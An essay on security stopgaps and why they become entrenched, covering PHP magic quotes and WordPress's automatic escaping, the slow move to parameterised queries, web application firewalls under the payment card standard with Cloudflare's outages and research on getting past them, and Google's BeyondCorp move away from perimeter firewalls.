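PHP, a programming language popular with beginners for building websites, had a feature called magic quotes that escaped visitors' input automatically. Before the programmer's code ran, it put a backslash in front of every quotation mark, backslash and null character in the input. PHP's developers included it to help prevent SQL injection, and it protected some beginners who had never heard of the problem.

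But PHP added the backslashes when the text arrived, with no information about where the program would use it. If Mr O'Brien filled in a form, an email to him could begin "Dear Mr O\\'Brien". If a careful programmer also escaped the name before storing it, the database kept the extra backslash. Magic quotes also failed in the ways described above. *Improvements for PHP application portability in PHP.next* (2011), a blog post about the coming version of PHP, pointed out that the feature ignored text encodings and the rules of particular databases, and gave no protection when a query used a number.

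Programmers could not switch magic quotes off from inside a running program. As the PHP consultancy thePHP.cc explains, a program had to undo whatever PHP had done before it could escape data correctly for its destination. It therefore had to check whether the feature was on and strip the backslashes if it was. Mistakes in this extra code caused further bugs.

The PHP Manual's *Magic Quotes* page recommended leaving the feature off and escaping data where necessary. In a proposal to retire it, Olson (2008, *Request for Comments*) wrote that PHP's developers all agreed people should stop using magic quotes. But some people used the feature, some just left it on, and others wrote code to check for it. It was on by default in PHP 5.2, then the current version. Olson planned to deprecate it in PHP 5.3, so that PHP would warn people against using it, and to remove it in PHP 6.

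PHP 5.3 deprecated magic quotes but left them on by default. The PHP developer Kalle Sommer Nielsen complained about this while the next version was in preparation. Another developer remarked on the PHP internals mailing list that "mq [magic quotes] resists", and reposted a five-year-old patch for removing the feature.

Convissor (2011), in a second *Request for Comments*, argued for caution because some people relied on magic quotes to protect their databases without knowing it, so switching the feature off would silently open security holes. PHP's warning appeared only if an administrator had explicitly turned magic quotes on. Those who had never touched the setting, and so were the least likely to know about it, saw no warning. Convissor proposed making the warnings reach them first and removing the feature over several major versions. The developers instead removed it in the next one,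 PHP 5.4, released in March 2012. Nobody seems to have counted the websites that lost protection as a result.

### The slashes that WordPress kept

Magic quotes survived in WordPress, a popular PHP program for running websites. WordPress has added the backslashes itself since 2005, whatever PHP's own setting, according to theblog.ca's *WordPress automatically adds slashes to all POST data* (2012). A developer explained in WordPress's bug tracker that this let outsiders who write plugins, or add-ons, rely on all input having backslashes without needing to check.

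In 2011 the WordPress developer ryan opened a ticket, *The Road to Magic Quotes Sanity*, to stop WordPress from automatically adding backslashes to user input. He suggested a pair of functions that would add or strip backslashes only while WordPress was still adding them automatically. Plugin authors could switch to these functions and test their code with the automatic backslashes on and off, and WordPress could eventually turn them off for good. Mark Jaquith replied that hoping to turn them off was futile, because some plugins would become insecure if their authors didn't adapt them, "and you know they won't". Aaron Campbell later estimated that removal would suddenly expose at least hundreds of plugins, and said that nobody had found an elegant way to avoid leaving thousands of sites vulnerable.

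Others in the discussion were less patient. Some had run into trouble with backslashes that PHP reported it wasn't adding, and one argued that if PHP could drop magic quotes without breaking the Internet, so could WordPress. The ticket is still open after 15 years. According to the reference page *wp_magic_quotes()*, the WordPress function that adds the backslashes runs on every request.

This is entrenchment in the strict sense, because WordPress's developers have repeatedly reviewed the stopgap and would like to remove it, but software they don't control depends on it. TYPO3, another PHP program for running websites, also used to add backslashes to all input, but it stopped once PHP had dropped the feature, according to TYPO3's *Important* notice. TYPO3's functions for reading input stripped the backslashes off again, so its developers could remove both steps at once without changing the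 text that code using those functions received. WordPress plugins, however, often read the altered input directly. The functions ryan proposed would have given WordPress something similar to TYPO3's.

### Why escaping outlasted the fix

At the end of the 1998 article, rain.forest.puppy told programmers to double quotation marks and check that numbers contained only digits, but said it was "best of all" to store the commands on the database server and pass the visitor's input to them as parameters. So the better method was published from the start, at least for Microsoft's database. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, a 2024 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, MySQL introduced prepared statements, its form of parameterised query, in 2004. Before then, PHP programmers, who commonly used MySQL, could often do no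 better with it than careful escaping.

Escaping remained common after 2004 partly because it was easy to add to existing code. A programmer could escape a value by adding one function call to an old query, but using parameters meant rewriting the query. PHP's older MySQL functions accepted only a complete command with the values already in it, so the programmer also had to switch to newer functions. Websites also ran on old versions of PHP for years. About two years after PHP 5.4 came out, one participant in the WordPress discussion estimated that roughly 10% of sites used it. Campbell explained that few site owners changed their PHP version unless their hosting company forced them to, and hosting companies held back because an upgrade could break customers' sites.

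Programmers also learned escaping from the documentation. A question in a copy of Stack Overflow's *Questions tagged [magic-quotes]* cites sample code from the PHP manual that checks whether magic quotes are on and, if they aren't, adds the backslashes itself. A beginner who copied it would have had portable code, but no hint that the command and the input could be sent separately. The standard definition of SQL injection, which GCVE's *CWE-89* page reproduces, describes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special characters, which makes cleaning the input sound like the obvious remedy. DC3's *VDP BugBytes* (2025), a US Defense Department bulletin, still recommended "appropriate input validation" along with safe coding practices.

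Escaping is hard to get right across a large program. If a website has 500 queries and its programmers have a 99.5% chance of escaping each one correctly, the chance that all 500 are correct is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. (The figures are invented, and real mistakes are not independent.) CISA and the FBI call sanitization brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

The same arithmetic would apply to parameterised queries if programmers had to remember to use them each time, so CISA and the FBI want software makers to give their programmers libraries that use the safe method by default, and to check every proposed change to the code. A tool can fairly easily flag a query built by joining pieces of text, but it is much harder to confirm that the programmer escaped every piece correctly for its place in the query and for the database receiving it.

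### Has SQL injection declined?

In an NCSC post, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. By then many websites relied on databases, and few had mitigated the risk. A decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults and methods, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. The post is mainly about attacks on AI systems and gives no figures for this history, so this account is best read as an experienced observer's judgement.

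SQL injection nevertheless rose from third to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the latest edition of an annual ranking by the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The ranking and the NCSC's account measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the ranking draws on 39,080 entries added to CVE, a public register of software flaws, between June 2024 and June 2025. For each type of weakness, MITRE counts the entries and averages their severity. It rescales each figure so that the lowest value among all types becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then calculates:

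score = frequency × severity × 100

A type of weakness with a rescaled frequency of 0.5 and a rescaled severity of 0.8 would score 40. The formula doesn't include how many people use the software or how often anybody attacks it, so a flaw in a little-used product counts as one entry, just like a flaw in a product with millions of users. For example, one entry from April 2026 in the GCVE database describes SQL injection through the name field of a free online-shopping project written in PHP. Entries usually concern products distributed to others, so a flaw in a website that a company built for itself would rarely appear.

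The number of SQL injection entries rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). But the whole register also grew, and changes in how entries are classified affected the counts. Programmers still write code with this flaw and researchers still find it, but the rise doesn't show that attacks on websites became more common.

Records of actual attacks fit the NCSC's account better. According to CISA's catalogue, attackers are known to have exploited only 4 of the SQL injection flaws behind the 2025 ranking, compared with 20 for a related weakness in which input becomes a command to the operating system. When MITRE applied the same formula to 182 exploited flaws alone, SQL injection dropped out of the top ten. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests possible reasons for such differences, including that scanning tools find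 some flaws easily and that some attacks are harder to detect.

CISA and the FBI issued their 2024 alert after criminals exploited a single SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer program to attack its users, affecting thousands of organisations. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA's later review of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years lists injection, a category broader than SQL injection, among a few avoidable errors that account for a disproportionate share of attacks. CISA blames software companies' culture for these persistent errors, since the technical remedies are well known.

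### When cleaning the input is the right fix

Some kinds of input cleaning are good practice with or without parameterised queries. A form that asks for a phone number should reject letters, if only to catch typing mistakes. The same check prevents the attack through numeric fields that rain.forest.puppy described, provided the program applies it every time. Where a visitor chooses which column to sort a table by, the program has to check the choice against a list of permitted columns, because a parameter cannot stand for a column name.

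Escaping can also be the correct way to put text into a web page. A page mixes text with markup, and `<` begins a piece of markup. If a visitor's comment contains that symbol, the program should write it as `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` without acting on it. The right encoding depends on where the text goes, since a link address has different rules from a paragraph, so the program has to encode the text when it builds the page. Magic quotes instead applied one rule to all input on arrival. Browser makers have since developed ways to keep visitors' text from running as a script, but ordinary pages still need this encoding.

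Escaping is a stopgap for database queries because the program still combines user input with the command, and escaping tries to keep that input from being read as part of the command. Perfect escaping removes the flaw from one query, but programmers have to remember to do it for every new query.

### Did escaping delay parameterised queries?

Programmers kept using escaping after parameters, a better method, became available. But escaping delayed the adoption of parameters only if it satisfied people who would otherwise have used them, and the NCSC's account suggests that this was not the main obstacle. If few vulnerable websites had mitigated the risk by 2010, most of their programmers were using neither method properly, rather than choosing escaping over parameters. Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early guide to the attack, likewise attributed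 the frequency of the flaw to programmers' poor understanding or complete ignorance of it.

Magic quotes are a more likely case of crowding out, because they worked without the programmer's knowledge. On a site with no escaping, the phone search breaks when somebody looks up O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. A programmer who investigates may learn what is wrong with the query. With magic quotes on, the search works and nobody complains, so the programmer may never discover that the code is unsafe. The hospital nurses' improvising prevented complaints in the same way. This effect would have been strongest between 2004, when MySQL gained prepared statements, and 2012, when PHP dropped magic quotes. It may continue among WordPress plugin developers.

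That is an inference from how the feature worked. Testing it would require comparing how quickly programmers adopted parameters in PHP and in languages that never escaped input automatically, while allowing for PHP's many beginners, who might have been slow to adopt them anyway. On the present evidence, escaping and parameterised queries mostly coexisted, though automatic escaping probably delayed the adoption of parameters somewhat in PHP. The NCSC attributes the eventual change to years of break-ins and the better defaults that followed.

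## 2002 to 2026: web application firewalls go from emergency patch to requirement

Parameterised queries only help people who can change the program. Many companies bought their website from a supplier or have lost the programmers who wrote it, and even those with their own programmers need time to find, rewrite and test every unsafe query. A web application firewall (WAF) can protect the site in the meantime by inspecting each request before it reaches the program. In 2002 the programmer Ivan Ristić released an early one, ModSecurity, as a free add-on for the Apache web server. Cloudflare, Amazon, Google and Microsoft now sell similar filters as a service. The payment card industry accepted WAFs as an alternative to code review in 2006 and effectively made them compulsory in 2025.

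### How ModSecurity handles a request

Unlike a packet filter, ModSecurity examines what a request contains. It runs inside the web server, so it sees the request after decryption. It first parses the request into fields, such as the page address, the cookies and each value the visitor entered. It then undoes common disguises, such as encoded characters, and compares the fields with its rules.

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rule in this kind of filter takes a certain action if a certain field meets a certain condition. One of its examples blocks a request if a field contains "DROP TABLE", the SQL command that deletes a table. Most real rules use regular expressions, patterns that can match many variants of a text. Owners can write their own rules, but they usually start with the Core Rule Set, a free collection from the non-profit OWASP. Many commercial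 WAFs also build on it.

One suspicious detail is weak evidence of an attack, so the Core Rule Set scores each request. Each matching rule adds two to five points, depending on how serious the match is, and ModSecurity blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold, which is five by default. Suppose the phone directory from the SQL injection example has two simplified rules. One adds three points for a quotation mark and the word "or" in the same field, and the other adds five points for a comparison that is always true.

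| Visitor's search | Points | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `O'Brien or O'Neill` | 3 | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| `Ada' OR 'a'='a` | 3 + 5 = 8 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |

A threshold of 5 gives the right result for all three searches, but the best setting for a real site depends on what its customers type. Owners can find that setting by running ModSecurity in a mode that logs matches without blocking anything.

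These rules list forbidden input, but a WAF can also use a list of permitted input and refuse everything else. In *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008), the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the payment card industry's security rules, recommended products that can do both. A list of permitted input is harder to get around, but somebody has to write one for every field and update it whenever the site changes.

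### Virtual patches and the time they buy

A virtual patch is a filter rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw while the software stays unrepaired. In the phone directory, a visitor could also search by number and add a database command after the digits. This ModSecurity rule stops that:

`SecRule ARGS:number "!@rx ^[0-9]+$" "id:1001,phase:2,deny,log"`

The rule runs in phase 2, after ModSecurity has received the whole request. If the field called `number` contains anything except digits, ModSecurity refuses the request and logs it. An administrator can write and test this rule in an afternoon without seeing the program's source code. But the program's query is as unsafe as before. If a programmer renames the field `phone`, or adds a second page that runs the same query with a different field, the rule no longer applies and ModSecurity gives no warning.

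Owners often need the extra time. Verizon's annual report on data breaches (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws overtook stolen login details as the most common way in. Verizon also examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in 2025, using CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

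Much of the data behind these figures comes from security vendors. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Qualys, which sells tools for finding and patching flaws, contributed more than a billion records. Qualys gains when companies worry about slow patching, and its customers may not be typical. The figures also cover all kinds of software, including much that no WAF could protect.

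Organisations don't seem to have become less diligent. Tenable, another vendor that contributed to the report, notes that the number of catalogued flaws to patch rose by nearly 50%. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have made 38 repairs and then 39. By this rough estimate, organisations fixed about as many flaws as before. That suggests they had reached the limit of their capacity, and gives little reason to think that filters had made them complacent.

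Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers try a flaw equally often every day and the owner takes 43 days to repair it. After one day, an administrator adds a virtual patch, a WAF rule that stops 80% of the attempts. One unprotected day plus 42 days at a fifth of the danger equals 1 + 0.2 × 42 = 9.4 unprotected days, instead of 43. But the rule may make the repair seem less urgent. If the repair slips to day 211, the exposure is 1 + 0.2 × 210 = 43, the same as repairing the flaw on day 43 with no rule. So a virtual patch can delay a repair by several months and still leave the owner safer, but it does harm if the repair never happens or if attackers learn to get around the rule.

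In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a vulnerable server without logging in. They rated its severity 10.0, the maximum, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, added WAF rules against the attack that week. It also began raising the amount of each request that its filter could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default limit in Next.js, a framework built on React (Cloudflare, 2025). Owners of affected sites still had to find and update every copy of the faulty software.

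Cloudflare describes this kind of protection as temporary. Graham-Cumming (2019), then the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that it had to react quickly "to give our customers a chance to patch their software". He gave the example of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which attackers tried to exploit in large numbers soon after its announcement. But a rule that Cloudflare adds automatically also protects customers who have never heard of the flaw. As with PHP's magic quotes, some of them may not realise they have anything to repair.

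### When the filter and the program disagree

A WAF parses each request, and then the program behind it parses the request again, usually with code written by different people. The standards for web requests are long and include obsolete and optional features, and programmers differ in how they handle malformed requests. Two parsers can therefore split the same request into different fields. The WAF may check a harmless piece of text and miss an attack that the program reads from another part of the request. Escaping can fail for a similar reason.

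Akhavani and colleagues tested how often this happens. They placed ModSecurity and the WAFs from Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, all with default settings, in front of small programs built with popular web frameworks. They began with attacks so plain that every WAF blocked them. Then they used a fuzzer, a tool that generates many variants of an input, to change other parts of the request without changing the attack.

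A request counted as a bypass only if it got past the WAF and the program behind it could still extract the attack. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, because most WAFs let through requests they can't parse, including many too garbled for any program to use.

The researchers sent 373,670 requests and found 1,207 distinct bypasses, counting separately for each pairing of a WAF with a framework. The bypass methods fall into 24 classes. The paper's abstract lists all five WAFs as bypassed, but the detailed results show no bypass of Amazon's.

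To see whether the findings mattered outside the laboratory, the researchers looked at the password-reset pages of about 50 popular websites. More than 90% accepted a second request format as well as their usual one, so an attacker could often choose whichever format the WAF handled worse. But the researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so they didn't measure how many were vulnerable. The makers of the four bypassed WAFs acknowledged the findings. Google paid a reward, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already retiring the rule set the researchers had tested.

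Akhavani and colleagues also wrote a program that sits in front of the WAF and either rewrites each request in a strict standard form or rejects it. They tested it on 63 of their bypasses. It rejected 55 and rewrote 8, all of which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. This is close to an underlying fix for the disagreement between parsers, but the prototype handles only one of the study's three request formats and does not fix the flaw in the program behind the WAF. The researchers did not blame vendors for parsing more loosely, because some customers' websites rely on nonstandard requests, which a strict filter would block.

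### False alarms and frozen rules

Even a loose filter blocks some legitimate visitors. In its 2008 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council warned that a WAF might stop large file uploads, text in foreign character sets and requests with unusual headers until somebody adjusted its rules.

False alarms can greatly outnumber attacks even if a WAF rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a shop receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its WAF catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other requests. It then flags about 1,090 requests a day, about 1,000 of them from ordinary visitors. If the WAF blocks them all, the shop loses customers. If it only raises alerts, somebody has to find the 90 attacks among them. The shop can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the WAF will then miss more attacks.

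After some years of such adjustments, a WAF contains virtual patches for particular flaws and exceptions for particular pages. The Council advised owners to check how every change to the WAF would affect their applications, and vice versa. That is sensible, but it makes removing old rules a lot of work. Like GitHub's engineers, an administrator has to find out what each old rule is for, and can safely delete a virtual patch only after programmers have repaired every copy of the flaw.

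Rules change much more often at a company that sells filtering. Graham-Cumming reported that Cloudflare had 3,868 rules in its managed set in July 2019 and had handled 476 requests to change them in the previous 60 days, or about one every three hours. The rules that customers write for their own sites are the most likely to stay unchanged, because no vendor's staff maintain them.

### Two Cloudflare outages

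Frequent changes carry a different risk, as Cloudflare's reports on two outages show. On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a new rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that uses a website to run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers. The rule ran in a test mode that blocked nothing, but Cloudflare's machines still had to check every request against it.

The rule contained a badly written regular expression. Part of it looked for any text, then any text again, then an equals sign. When an attempt to match fails, the software tries another way of dividing the text between the two "any text" parts. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for a simplified version of the pattern to match `x=x`, and 555 steps when there were 20 x's after the equals sign. On real traffic, the rule used up the processors that handled web requests on Cloudflare's machines worldwide. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its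 traffic, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages for 27 minutes.

Cloudflare normally released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to small groups of customers. It let WAF rules skip these stages so that it could respond quickly to attacks, although the rule that caused the outage was not urgent. Its engineers ended the outage by switching off the WAF worldwide at 14:07, and switched it back on at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, any customer who relied on one of its virtual patches was exposed to the flaw that the patch covered. Cloudflare then moved routine rule changes to staged releases, but kept the fast route for emergencies.

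The second outage, on 5 December 2025, came from the response to the React flaw. Cloudflare's engineers were increasing the filter's inspection limit in stages when they noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off. That change went through a system that updates every machine within seconds, and it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The outage affected customers who used Cloudflare's managed WAF rules on an older version of its software.

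The failure occurred when engineers used a killswitch, which quickly disables a faulty rule, on a type of rule they had never tried it on before. The protective rules against the React attack did not cause it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post, praises killswitches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. The case also gives administrators a reason to be nervous about switching off old rules. Cloudflare's newer software did not have the error because it was written in Rust, a language that prevents mistakes of that kind.

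After the outage, Cloudflare said it would change critical parts of its network so that a corrupt configuration file would no longer stop traffic. Those parts would instead return to a known good state or let requests through without scoring them. Engineers call the second option failing open, and the Council had warned in 2008 that a website is unprotected while its WAF is failing open. If a WAF is the only protection for an unrepaired flaw and it fails, the site's owner must choose between being offline and being exposed. An owner who has repaired the flaw can let traffic through with much less risk.

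For a single website, daily protection is well worth two interruptions of less than half an hour in six years. A longer outage on 18 November 2025, about two hours and ten minutes according to Cloudflare (2025), also followed a rapid change meant to improve customers' security. Because so many sites depend on one company's filter, they fail at the same time.

### How a WAF became a payment card requirement

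Companies that store, process or transmit payment card data have to follow a security standard written by the PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa set up. In 2006 the Council added requirement 6.6, which let owners of public web applications choose between having a specialist organisation review all their custom code for common flaws and installing an application-layer firewall. It was only a recommendation until 30 June 2008, when it became binding.

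Ristić (2008), in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, objected that the Council had treated code review and WAFs as alternatives, when they were very different techniques and companies needed both. He expected most companies to choose a WAF because code review was slow and expensive, and saw some danger that they would install it and never actively use it. His worry is more credible because he made his living from WAFs and the standard was increasing their sales, but it was a forecast, and he gave no figures.

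The Council's general manager, Bob Russo, also expected most companies to avoid code review. Securology's *PCI 1.1 Section 6.6* (2008), a practitioner's blog post, quotes an interview in which Russo said he would love everyone to review their source code, "but certainly, that's not going to happen", and that the firewall was "probably the best thing to do". The blogger complained that, 76 days before the deadline, companies still didn't know whether they had to fix the flaws a review found, and whether a firewall had to block attacks or only detect them.

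A week later the PCI Security Standards Council (2008) made the review option easier. Companies could now check their source code with an automated tool, or test the running website for flaws, either by hand or with a scanner. By October the Council's guidance described only tests of the running website. It said companies should ideally use both a review and a WAF, but accepted that many might find this too costly or complicated. It also said that companies with a WAF still needed to develop software securely.

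Companies could choose between the two options for almost 17 years. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) records that requirement 6.6 became 6.4.1 and that a new requirement, 6.4.2, would remove the review option. By then, the review option had become fairly demanding. Under the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a company that chose it had to have specialists review its web applications at least once a year and after significant changes, fix every flaw they found, and have the applications reviewed again.

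PCI DSS requirement 6.4.2 took effect after 31 March 2025. A company now needs "an automated technical solution" that continually detects and prevents attacks on its public web applications. The solution must be running, up to date and keeping logs, and it must either block attacks or raise alerts that somebody investigates immediately. The PCI Security Standards Council mentions a web application firewall only as an example, but it is the obvious choice. The Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement* explains that assessors should now mark 6.4.1, which 6.4.2 supersedes, as not applicable.

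A company that used to meet the rule by repairing its code every year must therefore pay for a filter as well. As in the earlier cost example, the mandate makes the underlying fix less worthwhile. The standard lets companies propose their own way of meeting a requirement's objective, but the objective here is protection "in real time against malicious attacks", which would be hard to meet by repairing code alone. The Council set no exit condition, so a company with clean reviews still cannot remove its filter. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, a vendor's guide, this version of the standard was still current in June 2026, when the Council invited comments on it.

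### The duties that remain

The Council did not replace secure programming with a filter. The current standard also contains these duties:

| Requirement | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 6.2.1 | Consider security at every stage of developing its own software |
| 6.2.2 | Train its programmers in secure coding at least once a year |
| 6.2.3 | Review custom code before release and correct the flaws |
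| 6.2.4 | Use methods that prevent or reduce common attacks, including SQL injection |
| 6.3.3 | Install patches for critical flaws within one month of their release |
| 6.5.1 | Check changes to custom software against 6.2.4 before putting them into use |

The code review requirement in 6.2.3 is older than the WAF mandate. The previous version of the standard had the same requirement under another number, so a company that chose a WAF under 6.6 still had to review its custom code before release. The review can be automated, but if people do it, someone other than the author has to check the code and a manager has to approve it.

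In 2025 the Council dropped the alternative of having specialists regularly examine the finished website. This matters most for old programs, since 6.2.3 doesn't require anyone to review code again if it hasn't changed. The standard still requires regular scans for flaws and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, so specialists may still find some of the same problems. For software that a company bought, the main duty is to install patches. The Council had extended the one-month deadline for patching to high-severity flaws in 2022, but the 2024 text applies it only to critical ones. Verizon's median of 43 days is longer than a month, although its figures include many organisations and flaws that the standard doesn't cover.

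The payment card rule clearly entrenches the WAF, because even a company with excellent code needs one, or an equivalent, to pass its assessment. There is much less evidence that the WAF crowded out repairs. Ristić predicted that companies would choose the cheaper option, and Russo thought the same. But if Russo was right that most companies would never have paid for a full code review, the WAF displaced few reviews and protected many sites that would otherwise have had neither. The other coding duties also limited how much repair work a WAF could displace, at least in companies that took them seriously.

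Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly companies that chose reviews and companies that chose a WAF repaired their websites between 2008 and 2025. They would have to allow for the likelihood that more careful companies chose reviews. The comparison will be harder for later years because companies that relied on reviews alone now have to run a filter too.

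## 2004 to 2026: attempts to replace the stopgaps

While the payment card industry was adding filters in front of websites, some security managers were trying to do without an older filter, the perimeter firewall. In the summer of 2003, a loose group of corporate chief information security officers began discussing how to do this. They formally founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004, according to Howells's *World without frontiers*. They named it after the biblical city whose walls fell down.

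### The Jericho Forum's challenge

The founders worked for large companies such as Royal Mail, the oil company BP and the chemical maker ICI. One of them, Paul Simmonds, said in 2004 that the corporate border was "actually a sieve" that kept out only unskilled attackers. He later told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter (*The de-perimeterisation of information security*, 2023). Its firewall had about 2,500 undocumented rules, and he did not know what they were for.

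The founders' businesses also could no longer do all their work behind a firewall. Oil companies exchanged data with the firms that surveyed their fields and maintained their rigs, and had employees working in other companies' offices. Paul Dorey, who ran security at BP, recalled that a private link to a new country could take a year to install, while the Internet was already available there.

The Forum's members also argued that perimeter thinking kept suppliers from designing the products companies needed, such as systems for managing identities across organisations. Simmonds described their pitch to suppliers as a promise that thirty global companies with large budgets would buy whatever met the Forum's principles.

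These frustrated customers knew the market firsthand, so their claim deserves some weight. But Spencer and Pizio also found that many of the technologies already existed in a basic form and were hard to scale up or connect to one another. Suppliers may have been slow because the work was difficult, and they had also been selling the firewalls that customers asked for.

The Jericho Forum's alternative was to protect each valuable thing separately. Its members liked to compare this to cash canisters that stain banknotes with ink if a thief opens them. Because the stained notes are worthless, a bank can put its cash machines in lighter housings and in more places. The Forum's 2007 "commandments" required every device to be able to survive on the open Internet. They allowed boundary firewalls to remain as basic protection, as long as individual systems and data could protect themselves.

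The Forum closed on 1 November 2013. Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced the closure for the Forum's parent body, The Open Group, and declared the mission accomplished because the whole industry now understood the idea. They gave no count of companies that had stopped relying on a perimeter. The Forum had persuaded the industry, but a year later two Google employees wrote that virtually every company still used firewalls to enforce perimeter security.

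In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave the idea a catchier name, "zero trust", meaning that a system should not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. He wrote that his generation of security professionals had grown up wanting a network with a crunchy outside and a chewy centre. Spencer and Pizio point out that Cheswick had coined that image in 1990 as a warning. They also credit Kindervag's version of the idea with giving suppliers something they knew how to sell.

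### How Google moved access away from the network

Google's BeyondCorp programme is the best-documented replacement of a corporate perimeter. Like other companies, Google had a privileged internal network whose computers could contact company servers directly. Employees elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a remote computer behave as if it were in the office. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explained that Google would instead assume its internal network was as dangerous as the public Internet, and decide whether to grant each request based on the user and the device.

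Their example is an engineer who opens Google's internal code-review site on a company laptop:

1. The request goes to an access proxy, a server on the Internet that stands in front of Google's internal applications. The laptop presents a certificate, a digital credential that identifies that one machine.
2. The proxy does not recognise the engineer, so it redirects the browser to a login page. The engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a short-lived token.
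3. The proxy now has proof of both the device and the user. It checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a sufficient level of trust.
4. If every check succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to the application. It repeats the checks on the next request.

The steps are the same in a Google office and in a coffee shop, so a device inside the building has no special access to the site. An attacker with a stolen password would also need a managed device.

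The level of trust in a device can change from day to day. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a laptop that has been offline for a while and lacks some minor updates, so it might keep access to some business applications and lose others. If it lacks a critical update, it may be able to reach only the services that repair it. To make such decisions, Google had to combine device data from more than 15 sources, which often identified the same machine in different ways. A small error in these records could lock thousands of employees out of their work.

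Google kept the old network running when it introduced the new system. Its first access policy for the new system copied the existing perimeter's rules so that engineers could test the system without disrupting anyone. They then moved each application behind the proxy in stages. At first, employees in the office went straight to the application while those outside used the proxy, and later everyone used it. As more applications became available through the proxy, Google limited the VPN to people with a proven need and withdrew it from those who had stopped using it.

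The remaining risk was that the new network would block a connection somebody's work depended on. Google therefore installed a program on employees' computers that compared their traffic with the new network's rules. At first it only logged violations. If more than 99.9% of a computer's traffic complied for 30 days, the computer became a candidate for the move. If more than 99.99% complied, the program began to block the traffic that didn't, and the user could turn the blocking off if something broke. After 30 successful days of blocking, Google could move the computer to the new network.

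*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that this automatic process moved more than half of Google's computers within a year. But new computers still started on the old network, where employees could keep adopting tools that would work only there. Google therefore reversed the default, site by site, and put every computer on the new network unless its user had an exception. Problems caused by the migration fell from 0.8% to 0.3% of the cases Google's support staff handled.

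### The exceptions that outlasted the plan

Google's engineers had taken precautions to keep exceptions from becoming permanent. Osborn and colleagues wrote that each exception for a service had an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. Peck and colleagues reported that Google opened temporary gaps in the new network only for services with a concrete plan to comply.

The exceptions nevertheless lasted much longer than Google expected. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) explains that full-time employees could give themselves an exception if they used a program known to be incompatible. Once most of the company had moved, managers lost interest, the remaining work was underfunded, and Google shut down the analysis that had shown which programs people were using. The number of people with exceptions grew, and the BeyondCorp team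 knew less and less about what those people needed. According to the paper, the last 20% of the migration took a disproportionate share of the effort.

Some of the programs were critical to financial operations or the security of buildings. Others had no official support and had "accidentally worked" because the old network allowed almost everything. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that if a network gives everyone broad access, people and systems will come to depend on that access. Entrenchment begins with this dependence, which can develop without anybody choosing it.

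Google eventually assigned a dedicated team to remove the exceptions. The team found somebody responsible for each group of users, tested a replacement with them, and announced the date of the change months ahead. Users could opt out for a limited time if they explained what had broken, and the explanations often led the team to programs it hadn't known about. Google removed the exception for printers by moving printing to an outside service that worked over ordinary encrypted web connections.

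The privileged network existed only in offices, so during the COVID-19 pandemic many teams switched to the VPN, which still trusted a computer partly because of its network address. Google accepted this as a compromise, since every permitted connection through the VPN had a known owner and nobody could build new dependencies on the old network. Even with one owner and a working replacement, Google needed a second temporary measure to get rid of the first, and in June 2023 it was still moving the last of these users off the VPN.

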